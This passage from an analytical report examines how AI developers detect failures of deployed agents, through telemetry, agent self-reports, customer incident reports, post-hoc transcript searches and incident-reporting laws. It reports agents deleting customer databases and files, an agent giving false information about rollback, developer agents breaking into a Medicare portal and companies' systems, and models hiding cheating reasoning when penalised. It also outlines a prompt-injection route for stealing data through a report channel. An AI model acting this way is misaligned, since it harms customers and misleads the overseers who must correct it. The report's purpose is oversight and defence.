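A shared transcript keeps the detail that aggregate analysis removes. The volunteers behind SWE-chat published whole sessions along with the resulting code, and Baumann and colleagues found security weaknesses in them that the users had not objected to. Developers could also study sessions from customers who agree in advance to share them, not only from those who send one because something went wrong.

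However, customers who volunteer to share their sessions may not resemble the rest. Early adopters working on public projects reveal little by sharing, while a bank with a production database has strong reasons to refuse. If 10% of sessions were open to the developer and failures were spread evenly, the fault in the worked example would appear in the shared sessions once a day, but it would never appear there if none of the affected customers had volunteered.

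A programmer can agree to share a session, but it may contain the employer's code and the names of the employer's customers, who have not consented. A company could instead run the agent on invented data and share those sessions. They would show how the agent handles the company's tools but would not reveal faults that depend on the real data.

### What the harness and the agent can report

Telemetry is data that software sends to its maker about how it is running. The harness sends it, not the model, so it can reach the product builder even when the model runs on Bedrock or the customer's own hardware. Claude Code's error reports are off by default on Bedrock, but a customer could turn them on.

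Ordinary telemetry would not have revealed the dropped table, because the command ran without an error. A more useful design would count how often Replit's customers restore a database soon after the agent deletes something. A restore at that point suggests the deletion was unwanted, and Replit could record it without collecting table names or conversation text.

Suppose such pairs normally occur 25 times a day, and a fault that deletes ten databases a day adds five, because half of those customers restore their data. By the formula used earlier for complaints, the rise would reach three standard deviations after nine days. The count would include near misses that complaints would rarely reveal, since customers who recover their data hardly ever complain. It would miss the five customers a day who never tried to restore anything, and it would not show why the agent deleted the data.

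An agent could tell the developer what went wrong if its harness gave it a way to report errors. The agent that deleted Craig's 48,000 files described the damage accurately, and the same message could have gone to Anthropic. But agents also claim success when they have failed, and the developer would receive no report of those failures. Such reports would therefore help most with failures that customers notice anyway.

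They would also include false alarms. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude ran a small office shop for Anthropic. When staff pointed out that a computer program could not deliver products in person wearing a blazer and tie, Claude tried to contact Anthropic's security team.

Training can also make self-reports less reliable, because a developer that penalises a model for each error it admits teaches it to admit fewer. OpenAI's researchers similarly found that penalising a model for reasoning openly about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour. To avoid this, a developer would have to keep the reports out of the model's scores, or reward accurate reports whether or not the model admits an error.

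An attacker could also try to steal data through a reporting channel, by hiding instructions in an email or web page that tell the agent to put confidential data in its report. To limit this risk, the harness could restrict the report to a few fixed fields, such as "deleted data" and "customer did not request it". The developer would still learn that something had gone wrong and could ask the customer for the transcript.

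### Incident reports from customers

Unlike a complaint, a customer's incident report is required by a procedure, whether or not anyone is angry. A bank could instruct its staff to file one whenever an agent deletes data, even if they restore the data within minutes. Incident reports would work in all four settings, and the customer would decide what leaves its systems.

Sidhu and colleagues propose principles for incident reports that would suit a company during an emergency. The initial report should require only what the reporter can reasonably provide, such as which system was involved, roughly how much harm it did and the suspected cause. The reporter should mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. A shared reference number would link later reports to the first, so the developer need not wait for a finished investigation.

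Doctors have official forms for reporting drug side effects, yet most side effects still go unreported. This suggests that formal reporting of agent failures would raise the probability that a failure is reported, but not to near 100%. Paying for reports might help. Eight of the 11 developers in Sidhu and colleagues' survey explicitly offer bug bounties, which are payments to people who report faults, mostly security weaknesses. A developer could offer the same terms for a reproducible example of an agent deleting something without permission.

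### Agents that the developers ran themselves

A developer can hold the full record of a failure and still take months to discover it. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, without authorisation. OpenAI was running the agent itself, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The clearest account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. The dates below are in Australian time.

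| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data from the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
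| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national security officials have heard | 92 |

OpenAI found the Medicare access during a search of what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs. It had begun the search because, in a separate incident in July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The record of the Medicare access had existed for weeks, but OpenAI had not yet checked whether any of its agents had entered other people's systems.

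Nobody in Australia complained when an OpenAI agent hacked a government health portal, because nobody there had noticed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would investigate why its own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

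More than a third of the wait came after OpenAI knew. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post that relays OpenAI's account, reports that the company had wanted to finish its investigation first and now thinks it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI could have sent a short initial report, of the kind Sidhu and colleagues propose, in August.

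Anthropic also found its agents' breaches by looking back at earlier tests after the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three companies during security tests dating back to April. A mistake in the set-up had given the models access to the internet. In one case Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real business because the business had the same name as a fictional company in the test, and reached a production database.

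Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test sessions to find the three breaches, or about one breach per 47,000 sessions if each occurred in a single session. On 9 September, it disclosed a fourth breach, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had committed in January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. The first review had overlooked a set of sessions that Anthropic identified in August, so the company took about seven months to learn that its agent had broken into a system during its test. It has since hired METR to investigate, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

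Searching customers' sessions for failures would be harder in most respects than searching security tests. An agent in a security test has no permission to enter a real company's systems, so any such entry counts as a failure. To recognize a failure in a customer's system, the developer would first have to know what the customer had allowed. But unlike the Australian agency, customers know they are using an agent and may eventually look for its mistakes.

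### What an investigator needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) ask in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* what someone would need in order to find out why an agent caused harm. They borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, which traces a chain of causes from an organisation's practices to an individual's error. Their framework divides causes into three kinds. System factors come from how a company built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and harness. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available to the agent. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

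To test these causes, an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include some of this information, and that developers and the companies that deploy agents keep the rest and provide it to investigators on request. Under this framework, the deletion at PocketOS has several possible explanations, and testing each one requires a different record.

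| Kind of cause | Possible explanation at PocketOS | Record that would test it | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Cursor's rule against destructive commands covered only Git | The standing instructions sent to the model that day | Cursor |
| Context: tools | A token meant for web domains could also delete storage | The token's permissions and the log of requests | Railway |
| Context: information | Nothing the agent had read said that the volume held live data | The tool results in the transcript | Cursor, perhaps Anthropic |
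| Cognitive | The model treated a credential mismatch as a reason to delete the volume | The model's reasoning before the command | Cursor or Anthropic, if either kept it |

More than one explanation can be true, and each calls for a different fix. Public incident databases can't show which are true, because contributors report voluntarily and seldom include sensitive material such as a model's reasoning or an agent's browsing history. Customers' own session files may also lack the reasoning, as those of AMD's team did.

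Even complete records may leave the cause uncertain. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, might together have caused the problem. A model's written reasoning may also be unreliable evidence if training has discouraged the model from mentioning certain things.

The recommendations would shorten the last part of the detection window, when a developer confirms a fault, but only if someone has already reported a problem. They also conflict with short data retention, which would have prevented an investigation of the Azure bill. A developer could delete the text of the conversation on schedule but keep a small record for longer, such as the commands, their times and the version of the instructions.

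### What developers say they monitor

Sidhu and colleagues read the published safety frameworks of 11 developers and marked which monitoring practices each one states explicitly.

| Practice | Developers that state it explicitly, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Bug bounties | 8 |
| Monitoring of users | 7 |
| Monitoring of outputs | 6 |
| Channels for reporting problems | 6 |
| Adversarial testing ("red teaming") | 5 |
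| Escalation and whistleblowing routes | 4 |
| Tracing outputs after they leave the developer | 2 |

About half also describe a process for responding to incidents. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA meet the criterion for tracing outputs downstream. NVIDIA's watermark shows that its model produced a piece of content, but it would not show which agent deleted a database table. Microsoft sells customers a service that monitors agents in production, so the customer sees a failure first and decides whether to report it.

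The survey covers only what companies publish, so a company without a mark may still follow the practice. The marks are also not entirely consistent, since the table treats xAI's bug bounty as ambiguous while the accompanying description states that xAI has one. None of the categories covers whether a developer looks for mistakes that its agent makes in customers' systems, so a company could earn every mark and still learn from a post on X that its agent had deleted a customer's database. The frameworks mainly address dangerous capabilities and hostile users.

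### Whether the law would require a report

Suppose a company that makes car-rental software operates in France, California and New York, and an agent deletes its database, as Cursor's agent did at PocketOS. The agent runs on a model from one of the largest developers. Nobody is hurt, but the company loses three months of bookings.

| Rule | Who would report | To whom | Deadline | Does the deletion qualify? |
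|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, here the product builder | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | Almost certainly not |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk, and the code of practice | The model developer | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay; 15 days under the code for serious harm to property | Possibly |
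| California's SB 53 | The model developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The model developer | The state | 72 hours | No |

The EU's rule for high-risk systems does not cover general coding agents. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents are AI systems under the AI Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. The high-risk category covers safety components of regulated products and systems used in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. The EU has also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

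The Act's duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models are more promising. These developers must report serious incidents, which include "serious harm to property". It is debatable whether a deleted database counts as property and whether losing three months of bookings counts as serious harm. The Act's definition excludes near misses, so the case for reporting is weaker if the host recovers the data, as Railway did. The developer would also have to conclude that its model contributed to the loss. The code of practice that spells out these duties is voluntary.

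California's law defines a "critical safety incident" in four ways. Two require death or injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Replit incident would not qualify, because the agent gave false information about rollback to Lemkin, a customer, and his contacts database posed no catastrophic risk. New York adopted California's definition in the final version of its law, which takes effect in January 2027, so the incident would not qualify there either.

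If the same command instead deleted a hospital's records and a patient died, the EU's definition would apply, and California's might too if the death counted as a loss of control over the model. The developer would have trouble telling the two cases apart by reading the transcript.

These duties also generally don't help a developer learn of failures. They require a company to tell a government what the company already knows, and the deadlines generally start when the company becomes aware of the incident. The EU Act makes one exception, which requires a company that uses a high-risk system to inform the provider immediately if it identifies a serious incident. Extending that duty to ordinary agents would shorten the detection window more than a faster deadline for developers would. European data protection law may also require the car-rental company to report the loss of its customers' personal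 data within 72 hours, but that report goes to a regulator, not to the agent's developer.

### Objections from customers and their staff

Companies have good reason to fear for their trade secrets if a developer analyses their sessions. Auditors of Anthropic's pilot failed to identify anyone, but that result is less reassuring for companies. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its summaries could expose a private tool, partly because the pilot used no Team, Enterprise or API data. That reason would no longer hold if it added those customers. A thousand employees of one firm could share the same internal software and so meet a minimum number of users. Requiring a minimum number of separate companies in each group would be a better safeguard, though it would hide faults that affect only one firm.

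An agent's transcript also records the employee who gave the instructions, including what they asked, when they worked and how often they changed their mind. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that developers obtain users' consent or anonymise the data rigorously, though they cite research showing that attackers can still recover sensitive information from anonymised text. Employees can't easily refuse consent once their employer has agreed to the terms. Access by the employer is a greater worry than access by the developer, which wants to know what the agent did and has little use for the employee's name. Staff who expect a manager to read their sessions may switch to an agent that the company doesn't know about, where nobody will find the failures.

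False alarms waste the customer's time as well as the developer's. A database administrator who receives 20 warnings a week about deletions that the staff intended will stop reading them, and will miss the warning about one that nobody intended. The developer can check only a sample of its alerts, because it needs just a few true cases to identify a fault, but each customer needs to hear about its own deleted table. Warnings to customers therefore need a much stricter threshold than alerts that only the developer's reviewers read.

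A developer that asks for more data than its competitors may lose the customers whose agent failures it most needs to see. If they move to a model on Bedrock that stores nothing, or to an open-weight model, the developer learns less. No company appears to have published how many customers it has lost this way. Anthropic evidently accepts some of the risk, since it has tightened the retention terms for its strongest models. A common legal minimum would remove the competitive disadvantage among developers that host their models, but it could not cover models that customers run on their own machines. Developers could also give customers something in return for the data. For example, the Azure user would probably have welcomed being told on the first day that the agent had rented an oversized database.
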